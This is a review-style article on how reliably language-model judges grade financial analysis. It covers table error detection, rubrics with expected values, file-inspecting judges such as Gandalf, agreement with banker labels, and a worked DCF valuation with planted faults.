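In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on tables from S&P 500 companies. Both models flagged every faulty table in the sample and no clean ones.

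However, each table came with a list of invented transactions that added up to its rows. Apple's cash of $29,965m, for example, was broken down into $18,000m from sales and $15,000m from selling investments, less $3,035m of payments. A model could check a row by recalculating it from the transactions, which is almost the same as having the expected value. The tables were also complete, so a total that didn't match its parts was a real error rather than the result of a missing line.

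Finding the faulty row was harder. When a table had one error, GPT-4 identified the right row 74% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 42%. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have detected that a total was wrong without identifying the row that caused it, or it may have responded to some other feature of the altered tables.

The published prompt is also puzzling, because it describes the input as an incorrect statement. If the same prompt was used for the clean tables, it should have encouraged false alarms. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are safe to use for a first check of tables. Their evidence supports this only for complete tables with matching transactions, which a judge grading a report wouldn't normally have.

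### Why the results disagree

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A model that can rebuild each row from transactions has an easier task than one that has to guess what is missing, as Panda's models did, or one that has to search a long document for fifteen kinds of error. Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *FinRule-Bench* but took all the tables from companies' 10-Ks for 2024. Models did well when asked whether a table complied with one named accounting rule, but much worse when they had to work out which of several rules it broke.

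The prompt can also affect how many errors a model reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives an example from outside finance, in which GPT-4o found one mistake in an English passage. When the prompt suggested there were six, it reported six, but five were trivial or not mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, reported only two errors in a passage when the prompt suggested five.

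The age of the models doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which date from 2023, raised no false alarms in their test. He and colleagues ran GPT-4o in May 2025 and later tried GPT-5 on a small English set, where it had 57% precision and 50% recall. In Panda's runs from March and May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did far better than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but the comparison isn't fully controlled because the newer models used default thinking settings.

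The same model can have very different false alarm rates on different tasks. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked twelve models to review code for computer hardware, using matched correct and faulty versions. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct versions, GPT-5.4 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 11%. On Panda's clean statements, the same three models had false alarm rates of 95%, 100% and 100%. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to reason step by step before giving its verdict. Panda's prompt already asked for the working first, so the lack of such an instruction can't explain the false alarms there.

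Newer models may do better, but the evidence for this also comes from code review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag calculates that models in the original experiment rejected about 61% of the correct programs when they had to explain and fix the faults they found. The newer models rejected 20% under the original scoring.

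Farrag then found that many programs labeled correct had real defects. With corrected labels, the newer models' false alarm rate was 5.9%, or 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. Panda's test could have a similar labeling problem. Its clean statements come from real filings, but Panda shortened them, and the remaining lines often don't add up, so a strict reader could reasonably call them inconsistent.

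## Giving the judge the right answer in advance

The models in Panda's test had to work out whether a number was wrong. A rubric can spare the judge that work by including the expected value. If a criterion reads "states 2025 revenue as $1,200m", the judge only has to find the revenue figure in the report on Larkmoor and compare the two numbers. It can then catch a wrong revenue figure that the report repeats consistently, which no check of the report against itself could do. It also doesn't have to add up the company's assets. GPT-4.1 rejected Cisco's clean statements because it added up an incomplete list of them.

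The judge still has to pick the right figure to compare, because a report may give revenue for several years or on several accounting bases.

An expected value also helps the judge check only one figure. Suppose the report puts Larkmoor's operating margin at 16%, when $180m ÷ $1,200m is 15%. If the rubric has no criterion for the margin, the report loses no marks for the error. If a report has 40 figures and the rubric gives expected values for 12 of them, a single random error has a 70% chance of falling outside the rubric. Three errors have a 33% chance of all falling outside it. Rubric authors choose the figures they think matter most, so the errors they miss should usually do less harm.

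### Why a judge may need the answer

Without an expected value, a judge must work out the answer itself or go by how plausible the report looks. Suppose it calculates growth by wrongly dividing the increase by the later year's revenue. It will get 16.7% for Larkmoor, pass the report that contains the same mistake and fail a report that correctly gives 20%. A judge that can't answer a question can therefore both miss errors and raise false alarms.

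Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions itself and grades responses to those correctly 95% of the time. On the other 20%, the hardest questions, its grades are no better than a coin toss and therefore useless. Its overall accuracy is still 86%, which looks respectable.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with fields including business and finance in mind. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, the researchers had people annotate 1,200 model responses and built a finance-themed benchmark. Judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. When given good human-written reference answers, they agreed much more with the annotators and favored their own answers less.

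Some of these questions are unlike checking a figure. One in the *No Free Labels* data asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership stakes, which could be answered well in many ways. By inference, a reference should help at least as much with checking a growth rate, which leaves less to interpret.

The argument also has a limit, because checking can be easier than solving. If a report sets out its valuation line by line, a judge can check each subtraction even if it couldn't build the valuation itself. The judge most needs the right answer in advance for figures that someone has to look up and for methods that take expertise to choose.

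### Agreement with human graders

*Fin-RATE* gives some idea of how reliable judges are when they have a reference. Its three judges had to grade using only the supplied reference or source text. The researchers compared the judges' grades with human grades on 4,500 questions, 1,500 of each type, and then combined the judges into a weighted panel.

| Judge | Agreement on single-filing questions | Agreement on company comparisons | Agreement on changes over several years |
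|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.1% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Weighted panel | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The panel's results probably overstate its agreement with human graders slightly, because the researchers tried many combinations of weights and kept those that agreed best with the same human grades they then reported. For comparisons and multi-year questions, the panel barely improved on GPT-5 alone.

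Agreement of about 90% leaves about one grade in ten in dispute, and the figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors. The researchers also didn't run the judges without a reference, so the results can't show how much having one helped.

### Rubrics that follow the calculation

The expected values given to a judge can include the intermediate results of a calculation as well as the final answer. For *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), 52 finance professionals wrote 928 research questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric that splits the derivation into steps. A second expert redid each calculation and audited the rubric. The rubrics contain 15,656 yes-or-no criteria, with exact values and periods where applicable, and a judge can apply each criterion without reading the others.

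One question asks how much the annual recurring revenue of Udemy's business division would grow if the division kept 97% of its existing revenue and added $25m from new customers. The rubric awards points as follows:

- Current revenue of $527.20m: 1 point
- Retention rate of 97%: 3 points
- Retained revenue of $527.20m × 97% = $511.38m: 2 points for the method and 5 for the result
- New revenue of $25m: 1 point
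- Next year's revenue of $511.38m + $25m = $536.38m: 2 points for the method and 5 for the result
- Increase of $9.18m: 1 point
- Growth of $9.18m ÷ $527.20m = 1.74%: 10 points

An answer that divides by next year's revenue gets 1.71%, loses the last 10 points and keeps the other 20. If the retention rate is misread as 96%, the answer loses 24 points even when all the calculations are done correctly, because every later value is wrong too. The rubric has no rule for crediting correct work that starts from a wrong input, so an early mistake loses far more points than a late one.

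Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored highest on the rubrics, at 58.8% each. GPT-5.5 also had the highest final-answer accuracy, at 44.3%. On average, the models' rubric scores were 15.95 percentage points higher than their final-answer accuracy.

Much of that gap is partial credit for wrong answers. To score 58.8%, GPT-5.5 must have earned at least 26% of the points on its wrong answers on average, even if all its correct answers earned full marks. The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on final answers but trailed it by 2.3 points on the rubrics. All the scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that its in-house agent and at least one other leading system had failed.

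Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, graded every answer and almost always agreed on whether the final result was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.952 for every model. The judges differed more on the steps, where Claude's score for GPT-5.5 was 5.3 points higher than Gemini's. Both judges had the same reference answer, so their agreement is not evidence that the reference was right.

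### Checks that an answer must pass

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark treats some expected values as essential. Each of its 927 questions has weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and other answers receive the weighted average of their checks. A stricter measure gives credit only if an answer passes every check. A jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the answers.

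If the value per share were a dealbreaker for Larkmoor, the report that added net debt would score 0 instead of 0.77. But a faultless report would also score 0 if the judge wrongly failed it on that check, so it is especially important that a dealbreaker's expected value is right.

On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 of the benchmark with 65.4%. Vals AI gives two figures, 50.88% and 55.79%, for the best score when an answer must pass every check. The best score by category ranged from 84.8% for earnings analysis to 34.5% for financial modeling.

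Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37%, but it scored 51.51% on version 2, which has harder questions and tighter tolerances as well as dealbreakers.

One published answer passed every check but included figures that the question didn't ask for. The question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, which year came closer, and what its medical loss ratios were. This ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical costs, and an insurer owes a rebate if the ratio falls below a legal minimum. The answer also gave ratios for four business segments, several balance-sheet liabilities and an alternative calculation. If the checks covered only the question, nobody graded these additional figures.

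The same answer concludes that Centene owed no rebate on a company-wide basis, then notes that the law applies the minimum to individual plans and that some of them had built up rebate liabilities. A response of just "yes" could therefore be defensible, but a check with "no" as its expected value would fail it.

### How FinAutoRubric finds expected values

Expert rubrics take a lot of work, and new filings can make them outdated. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which experts write general guidance once, and language models and code then produce a rubric for each question. One example question is what share of Texas Roadhouse's capital expenditure went to its Bubba's 33 restaurants, as a simple average over the five quarters it had reported by 9 January 2026.

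The system first separates the task (averaging a spending share) from details such as the company and period. It then looks for a match in a bank of 200 common tasks, each with criteria that follow the experts' principles. Before any research begins, code divides 100 points equally among the results the question asks for. Lee and colleagues fix the points this early so that they can't be influenced by the values the model finds or its guesses about what matters. The Texas Roadhouse question asks for only one result, so that result received all 100 points.

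Next, a writer agent using GPT-5.6 Sol looks for the expected values with web search and Python. Each value must come from a cited source or from a script the agent has run, and no source may be dated after a set cutoff. The agent leaves a value unresolved if it can't support it. The agent never sees a reference answer or any response that the rubric will grade.

For Texas Roadhouse, the agent used four 10-Qs and a 10-K. It calculated the fourth quarter of 2024 by subtracting the first 39 weeks from the full year. Bubba's 33 accounted for $13.3m of that quarter's $107.8m total spending, or 12.3%. Its share averaged 11.8% over the five quarters.

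A reviewer agent using Claude Opus 5, a model from a different developer, then reopened all five filings and recalculated the result. Two unrelated models should be less likely to make the same mistake, though both can still misread an ambiguous question.

Another Claude session reviewed the whole rubric. It objected that an answer would lose all 100 points for one arithmetic error, so it cut the points for the final percentage to 60 and gave 20 for the correct quarters and averaging method and 20 for the fourth-quarter calculation. The change passed the coded rules because the points still added up to 100, the final percentage, which was the requested result, kept more than half of them, and a fresh session confirmed the new version. If a rubric can't pass these rules, the system stops and asks a person to step in.

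The reviews seem to help. When Lee and colleagues ran the system without them on 50 BigFinanceBench questions, the share of the experts' criteria that it reproduced with the same expected value fell from 60.8% to 41.9%.

### Several conventions, one at a time

The Texas Roadhouse question can be read two ways. The average of the five quarterly percentages is 11.8%, but total spending on Bubba's 33 divided by total capital expenditure over the same quarters gives 11.4%. The system recorded both readings and rejected the second because the question asks for a simple average.

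When the evidence supports more than one convention, the rubric lists an accepted value for each, along with the choices behind it. An answer can follow any one of these conventions but can't combine them.

Suppose a question asks for Larkmoor's value and earnings per share without saying which share count to use. With equity of $2,000m and net income of $120m, the accepted pairs are:

- Basic, with 100m shares: $20.00 of value and $1.20 of earnings
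- Diluted, with 104m shares: $19.23 of value and $1.15 of earnings

An answer of $20.00 and $1.15 uses two acceptable numbers but mixes the share counts. Dividing the first by the second values the company at 17.4 times its earnings, while either consistent pair gives about 16.7. A rubric that lists the accepted values for each figure separately would allow this error.

### How close the rubrics come to the experts'

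Lee and colleagues compared their rubrics with expert rubrics for 125 questions from the BigFinanceBench, Finance Agent and FrontierFinance benchmarks. Three language models scored eight responses to each question under both rubrics. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rubrics' rankings of the responses agree, from 1 if they match to −1 if one reverses the other.

| Measure | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent |
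|---|---|---|---|
| Expert criteria matched, whatever the value | 77.7% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Expert criteria matched with the same expected value | 60.8% | 40.7% | 80.8% |
| Best rival method, with the same expected value | 32.5% | 32.9% | 46.4% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.616 | 0.510 | 0.678 |
| Average difference in score (percentage points) | 19.0 | 22.2 | 19.2 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.616 would mean the two rubrics put about 81% of pairs of responses in the same order. The scores differed by about 20 points, so the generated rubrics are better for ranking responses than for deciding whether one is good enough.

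The results also suggest that naming the right criteria isn't enough. Qworld, a rival method, matched 91.8% of the expert criteria on BigFinanceBench when matches didn't have to include the values, but only 24.1% when they did. Its rankings agreed least with the experts', with a tau of 0.423. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expected values.

Only a small test used human grades of the responses. On ten finance tasks from a benchmark called ProfBench, scores under the generated rubrics put 22 of 26 pairs of responses in the same order as the human graders did. The best rival matched the graders on 20 of 26, so the difference could be due to chance. Three of the developers' in-house analysts also compared generated and expert rubrics without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 comparisons and the expert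 one in 21.

Lee and colleagues also used the system to write a benchmark of 100 questions, then tested six newer models on it. The standard deviation of the judges' scores for each model was between 0.8 and 1.8 points on criteria with numeric expected values, and between 2.3 and 7.0 points on criteria that call for judgment. Judges evidently disagree less when the rubric gives a number, whether or not that number is correct.

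GPT-6 Astra, a later model than the one that wrote the rubrics, scored highest with 77.3%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a weaker model can write rubrics for a stronger one, because the values in the rubrics rest on evidence instead of the weaker model's own ability. That would avoid the problem in *No Free Labels*, but the score alone isn't enough to establish it. Mistakes in the rubrics could account for some of the missing 22.7%, and no experts verified the scores.

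### When the expected value is wrong

A judge that relies on the reference will also repeat its mistakes. One expert rubric in BigFinanceBench covers the ratio of debt to earnings at QVC, the television retailer. The rubric has the correct earnings figure under the company's own measure, $888m, but two later criteria divide by $880m, even though the final criteria use the ratios that $888m gives. A judge that applied the criteria literally would give a faultless answer 32 of the 36 points, or 89%.

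Other errors are factual. An expert rubric for Intel states that revenue in two divisions fell in 2024, but both grew. Another, for Tesla, gives automotive sales of $18.83bn for the fourth quarter of 2024, which one of the analysts identified as the third-quarter figure. A judge using this rubric would penalize a report that gave the correct figure of $18.66bn.

The generated rubric for Tesla has the correct figure but allows a 1% margin, so it would accept anything up to about $18.85bn, including the third-quarter figure.

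Lee and colleagues count three faulty expert rubrics among the 45 that the analysts reviewed. Their count omits the QVC rubric, which was also in that sample, so at least four were faulty, or 9%. They don't give an equivalent error rate for the generated rubrics, so we can't tell from the comparison which kind is more accurate.

The generated rubrics can be wrong. One question about the restaurant chain Chipotle assumed an increase in new store openings, but the rubric applied the increase to all stores open at year-end. The system had recorded both readings. The reviewer checked the calculation against the chosen reading without questioning the choice, so reopening the sources and redoing the arithmetic couldn't expose the mistake.

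Lee and colleagues found this error by altering answers to break a condition in the question, such as its period or scope, and grading them again. Scores fell for 41 of the 50 altered answers, stayed the same for eight and rose for one, the Chipotle answer. Its score went from 0 to 55 points when the alteration made it match the rubric's misreading.

The risk may be greater if the expected values come from other models' reports. Lee and colleagues cite *FinResearchBench II* (2026), by Luan and colleagues, as a benchmark that uses model-written financial reports to derive its rubrics, which its title describes as "consensus-derived". Consensus can remove isolated mistakes. If each of five reports independently had a 20% chance of making the same error, a majority would make it about 6% of the time. But if all five relied on the same mislabeled web page, they would be right or wrong together,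 and the chance would stay at 20%.

A consensus can also omit things. If every model leaves out the subtraction of Larkmoor's net debt, their reports will all give a value of $24 a share, and a judge using a rubric drawn only from those reports will fail a report that correctly gives $20.

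## What the judge is allowed to open

An expected value is useful only if the judge can find the matching figure in the report. That is easy when the report is a page of text, but an analyst's valuation of Larkmoor would more likely be an Excel workbook with linked sheets, plus a memo that quotes the results. Suppose the rubric requires the $20 value per share to come from a formula. A judge that sees only the sheet's text finds "$20.00" and can't tell whether a formula produced it or the model typed it in. Opening the workbook lets the judge read the formula. The judge can also raise net debt from $400m to $500m in a copy and check that the value falls to $19.

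### Four ways to inspect the same work

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared four judges that grade the work of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that carries out a long task with tools such as a file system and a Python interpreter. The judges differ in what they inspect:

- AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions, including each tool call and its output, but never opens the finished files.
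- Archipelago records which files the agent changed, extracts their text and grades from that.
- Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed procedure to locate and read the files with its own tools.
- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues developed, is itself an agent. It opens files in their original formats, runs code on them and decides what to inspect for each criterion.

Agents often build a spreadsheet by writing a Python script, so the log contains the formulas and numbers that the script should have written. It is a weaker guide to the finished sheet. Screenshots have gaps too. Outside finance, *OpenComputer* (2026) compared human verdicts on 120 computer tasks with those of a judge that read logs and screenshots, and with those of code that inspected the final state of the software. The code agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed with them on 95. Typing two entries into one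 spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, for example, is a mistake that is hard to see in a screenshot.

Gandalf follows three design principles. The first, reactive verification, means that the judge chooses each step based on what it has found so far, because two similar criteria can require different files. The second, environment alignment, gives the judge the same files, software and data tools that the agent had. Gandalf works on a temporary copy and can't alter the original. The third, domain guidance, is a document that people write once for a whole set of tasks, describing professional conventions.

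### How bankers labeled the test data

The tasks come from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built with 502 current and former investment bankers. It has 100 assignments of the kind junior bankers do, such as merger models, cash flow valuations and pitch decks, which take a banker five hours on average. The agent can search SEC filings and market data, and it delivers its work as spreadsheets, slides and documents. Most rubrics have over 100 criteria. Those with the highest weight are labeled critical and can also serve as a condition for passing. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half the criteria.

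BankerVerifierBench, which Dücker and colleagues created from this benchmark, tests the judges instead of the agents. It contains one attempt at each of 24 randomly chosen tasks, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5, with 2,464 criteria in total. Two practicing investment bankers independently opened the files and marked each criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. A senior reviewer settled the remaining disagreements, about 195, and corrected some of the other verdicts. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met.

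A language model sorted the criteria by what they demand of a judge. Three of its nine types concern numbers directly and cover nearly half of all criteria:

- Recomputing a metric (21.2%). The judge has to find the inputs, apply the right formula and compare the result with the stated one. An example is the ratio of enterprise value to EBITDA.
- Matching a data point to its source (16.2%). The judge has to find one number and compare it with the task instructions or the source data.
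- Tracing a value across sheets or files (9.2%). The judge has to find the value in both places and check that they agree, which may mean following the formulas that link them.

### Why plain accuracy flatters a lenient judge

A judge that marked every criterion as met would be right 66.3% of the time without catching a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore use F1 on unmet criteria:

F1 = 2 × faults caught ÷ (2 × faults caught + false alarms + missed errors)

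A fault here is an unmet criterion. A judge that always answers "met" catches no faults and scores 0, while one that always answers "unmet" scores 0.504. A useful judge has to score much higher than 0.504.

In an average run with Gemini 3 Flash as its model, Gandalf caught 716 of the 831 faults, missed 115, and wrongly flagged 111 of the 1,633 criteria that were met. Its F1 was therefore (2 × 716) ÷ (2 × 716 + 111 + 115), or 0.864.

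### What each design achieved

All four judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash in the main comparison. The cost is for grading all 24 tasks once.

| Judge | What it inspects | Wrong verdicts | F1 on unmet criteria | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Log of actions | 11.1% | Below 0.864 | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | Extracted text | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, by a fixed procedure | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 |
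| Gandalf | Files, with code and free choice of steps | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 |

More access didn't always make a judge more accurate. Gandalf's lead over Archipelago is small enough to be due to chance, and AutoRubric, which opened no files, made far fewer mistakes than Agent-as-a-Judge, which did open them. Agent-as-a-Judge missed 296 of the 831 faults. Dücker and colleagues suggest that its general-purpose reading tools struggle to extract formulas and layout from workbooks.

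Much of the cost difference seems to come from batching. Gandalf graded about half a rubric in each session and reused files it had already inspected, while AutoRubric and Archipelago sent their evidence again for every criterion. When Gandalf graded only four criteria per session, its cost rose to $71.85, more than Archipelago's. Grading sixteen criteria per session gave the best F1 in that experiment, 0.880, and cost $25.72.

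Access made a much bigger difference with GPT-5.4, a stricter model. Gandalf scored 0.892 and Archipelago 0.765. The reported changes in error counts imply that Archipelago's false alarms rose from 156 to about 394, nearly a quarter of met criteria, while Gandalf's rose from 111 to about 156. GPT-5.4 probably marked criteria as unmet when it couldn't find the evidence for them, and extracted text probably left more of that evidence out.

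The pattern was similar in a second dataset, which covers personal-assistant tasks such as sending a message or booking an appointment. Archipelago wrongly failed about 80 of the 160 criteria the agent had met, and Gandalf about 6. AutoRubric came close to Gandalf, with an F1 of 0.934 against 0.955. The action log is good evidence of whether an agent sent a message, so reading it was nearly as good as inspecting the software for these tasks.

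Archipelago can be very accurate when there is little to extract. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), it used Gemini 3 Flash and matched 98.5% of 747 expert verdicts on work in banking, consulting and law. But 422 of that benchmark's 480 tasks require only a message, stating, for example, a single price-earnings ratio. On the bankers' workbooks and slides, the same design with the same model got 10.3% of verdicts wrong.

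A short written report on Larkmoor is closer to those messages than to a merger model, so the judge may need only extracted text to read it. The judge might still need to open the report's sources. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gives its judge one tool for searching SEC filings and another for reading Excel files.

Text extraction can also preserve more than displayed values. The judge in *MBABench-2.0* (2026) reads workbooks as text and receives a list of their stored settings. Code checks 20 of the criteria, including whether the final calculation is accurate.

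Dücker and colleagues developed both Gandalf and the test, which is a reason for caution. But RewardKit, a separately developed judge that also works as an agent among the original files, did about as well. With GPT-5.4-Mini, it scored 0.884 to Gandalf's 0.883 and cost less. The result therefore seems to depend on their shared approach rather than on anything particular to Gandalf.

### Whether numbers are harder to grade

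The share of wrong verdicts varied widely between types of criteria. These results are again for Gemini 3 Flash.

| What the judge has to do | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a data point to its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Check that required parts are present | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Recompute a metric | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
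| Check dates and sequence | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Check labels | 9.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Check disclosures and narrative | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Check accounting logic | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Judge visual style | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

Gandalf got 7.9% of verdicts wrong across the three numeric types of criteria, compared with 10.3% on everything else. But it was about three times as likely to be wrong when tracing a value across files as when matching a single data point. Opening the files didn't help with tracing, since AutoRubric and Archipelago did marginally better using logs and text.

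On recomputed metrics, Archipelago's error rate was only two points higher than Gandalf's. Lau and colleagues argue that text extraction turns formulas into plain values, so a judge like Archipelago can't verify the formulas at all, which is a good reason to expect a larger gap. But many of the criteria state the expected value, for example "within ±5% of $102.1bn", and a judge can check that from the displayed number without seeing how the agent calculated it. The 7.0% error rate therefore doesn't show how well Gandalf would recompute a metric if the rubric didn't give the answer.

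The table also counts all wrong verdicts equally, a weakness that F1 avoids. If nearly all the data-point criteria were met, even a lenient judge would have a low error rate on them.

In earlier results from BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues found that Gandalf wrongly passed 13.2% of the unmet criteria for technical correctness (methods and key figures) and 22.7% of those for internal consistency (matching numbers and names across files). The worst category was following instructions, at 39.6%. Both studies suggest that a wrong figure is easier to catch than a conflict between two parts of the same work.

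### What guidance and data tools add

Gandalf's data tools let the judge look up filings and market data. Dücker and colleagues switched these tools and Gandalf's banking guidance on and off separately. The four combinations had F1 scores between 0.873 and 0.881, and none of the differences was distinguishable from chance.

The guidance changed the kind of mistakes Gandalf made. With it, Gandalf marked 2.2 percentage points more criteria as unmet. It missed fewer faults but raised more false alarms, so its F1 score hardly changed.

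The data tools may have added little because the judge already had most of what they could supply. The agent had saved filings and market data from its searches alongside its work, and many criteria included the expected value. If a criterion were only "uses Larkmoor's latest reported revenue", and the agent had never downloaded the latest 10-K, the judge would have to look for the figure. The experiment doesn't show that a judge can do without data tools in that situation. Gandalf could also open the agent's files throughout, so the experiment didn't test the effect of removing that access.

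### What agreement with bankers proves

The earlier BankerToolBench study covered 13 tasks and 1,356 criteria. Two bankers graded each criterion and a third settled disagreements. Gandalf matched the final labels on 88.2% of the criteria, while the two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%. Lau and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a trained human grader.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first measures the judge against labels that a third banker had corrected, while the second measures one uncorrected banker against another. Against the final labels, the bankers scored 90.9% and 85.8%, which puts Gandalf between them. Even this comparison favors the bankers, because their own verdicts helped to produce the labels.

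Gandalf passed 18.6% of the unmet criteria and failed 6.7% of the met ones, so it was much more likely to miss a given fault than to reject a given item of sound work.

The two bankers also seem to have sometimes made the same mistake. They agreed on 84.6% of the criteria, and on the other 15.4% exactly one of them must have matched the final label. If the final labels had kept every verdict the two shared, their scores would add up to 84.6% × 2 + 15.4% = 184.6%. They add up to 176.7%, so the final label contradicts both bankers on about 4% of the criteria, assuming all the percentages cover the same ones. The review may have missed other shared mistakes.

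People miss faults when nobody tells them what to look for. In a separate exercise, Lau and colleagues asked bankers to choose the better of two pieces of AI work. Many later admitted that they hadn't checked whether key values in the spreadsheets came from formulas, although they consider this essential. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, had students inspect 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that other students had made. The inspectors found 54 of the errors, or 56%. They found 69% of the slips in entering a formula or number, but only 48% of the errors in planning what to enter. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports similar rates, 50% to 60%, for errors that experimenters had planted.

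Bankers with a rubric should do much better than students with no list of checks, but any faults the bankers miss will distort the measurement of the judge. Suppose 30 of 100 criteria are unmet and the human labels identify only 24 of them. A judge that copied the labels would have 100% agreement and miss 6 faults. A perfect judge would have 94% agreement, and the 6 extra faults it caught would count as false alarms.

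This matters more as judges become stricter. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Gandalf caught about 809 of the 831 labeled faults but raised about 266 false alarms, and its F1 fell slightly to 0.849. Some of those alarms could be faults the bankers overlooked, like the unlabeled defects Farrag found in code review. Having a senior banker recheck the 266 would show whether GPT-6.1 Sol is too strict or the labels are too lenient.

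High agreement is good evidence that a judge can apply a rubric about as a banker would, but not that the work it passes is free of errors. Planted errors avoid part of this problem because the experimenter knows where they are. *MBABench* (2026) tests its judge both on planted errors and against experts' grades.

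## Valuation arithmetic in spreadsheets

The bankers' workbooks include discounted cash flow (DCF) valuations, which estimate what a company's future cash is worth today. These have many more places for errors than the four-line valuation of Larkmoor. According to *MBABench*, a DCF is the most common way to value a company. It is hard to grade because a DCF with a serious mistake usually still gives a believable share price.

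### Five steps to a share price

This example values Larkmoor at 31 December 2025.

1. Forecast the free cash flow, which is the cash left for lenders and shareholders after tax and investment. It equals operating income − tax + depreciation and amortization − capital expenditure − the increase in working capital (mainly inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus unpaid supplier bills). For 2026, that is $200m − $50m + $62m − $64m − $4m = $144m. Growth of 3% a year gives $148.3m for 2027 and $152.8m for 2028.
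2. Calculate the discount rate, usually the weighted average cost of capital (WACC). It equals equity's share of the company's value × the return shareholders require + debt's share × the interest rate × (1 − the tax rate). With $2,000m of equity and $400m of net debt, the shares are 5/6 and 1/6. If shareholders require 9.9%, lenders charge 6% and the tax rate is 25%, the WACC is 8.25% + 0.75% = 9%.
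3. Calculate the terminal value, which covers all the years after the forecast. It equals the last forecast cash flow × (1 + growth) ÷ (discount rate − growth), or $152.8m × 1.03 ÷ 6% = $2,623m at the end of 2028.
4. Convert everything to its value on the valuation date by dividing an amount due in t years by 1.09ᵗ. This gives $132.1m + $124.8m + $118.0m for the three forecast years and $2,025.1m for the terminal value, so enterprise value is $2,400m.
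5. Cross the "bridge" from enterprise value to equity value by subtracting net debt. $2,400m − $400m = $2,000m, or $20 a share.

The result matches the one-line formula used earlier because cash flow grows by 3% every year. The terminal value makes up 84% of enterprise value, so a mistake there affects the valuation more than a mistake in a single year's forecast.

The discount rate depends on the equity value, which the valuation is meant to calculate. Analysts deal with this circularity by guessing an equity value, running the valuation, and repeating it with each new value until the input and output match.

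### Breaking each step once

Each row of this table adds one fault to the correct valuation.

| Step | Fault | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | | $20.00 |
| Forecast | Adds the increase in working capital each year instead of subtracting it | $21.33 |
| Discount rate | Starts from a guess of $1,200m for equity and never updates it, which gives 8.55% | $21.95 |
| Terminal value | Leaves out the growth from 2028 to 2029 | $19.41 |
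| Valuation date | Discounts every amount by one year too many | $18.02 |
| Bridge | Subtracts net debt twice | $16.00 |

None of these values would look strange with the shares trading at $22. Faults can also cancel out. A workbook with both the wrong discount rate and the extra year of discounting gives $19.90, which would pass a check with a 1% tolerance.

Leaving out a year of growth and discounting for an extra year are ordinary mistakes. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a guide to valuing shares by their dividends that warns against the first mistake. The second can come from Excel's NPV function, which assumes that the first amount in its range arrives one period from now. If the range starts with a zero for 2025, every later amount is discounted for an extra year.

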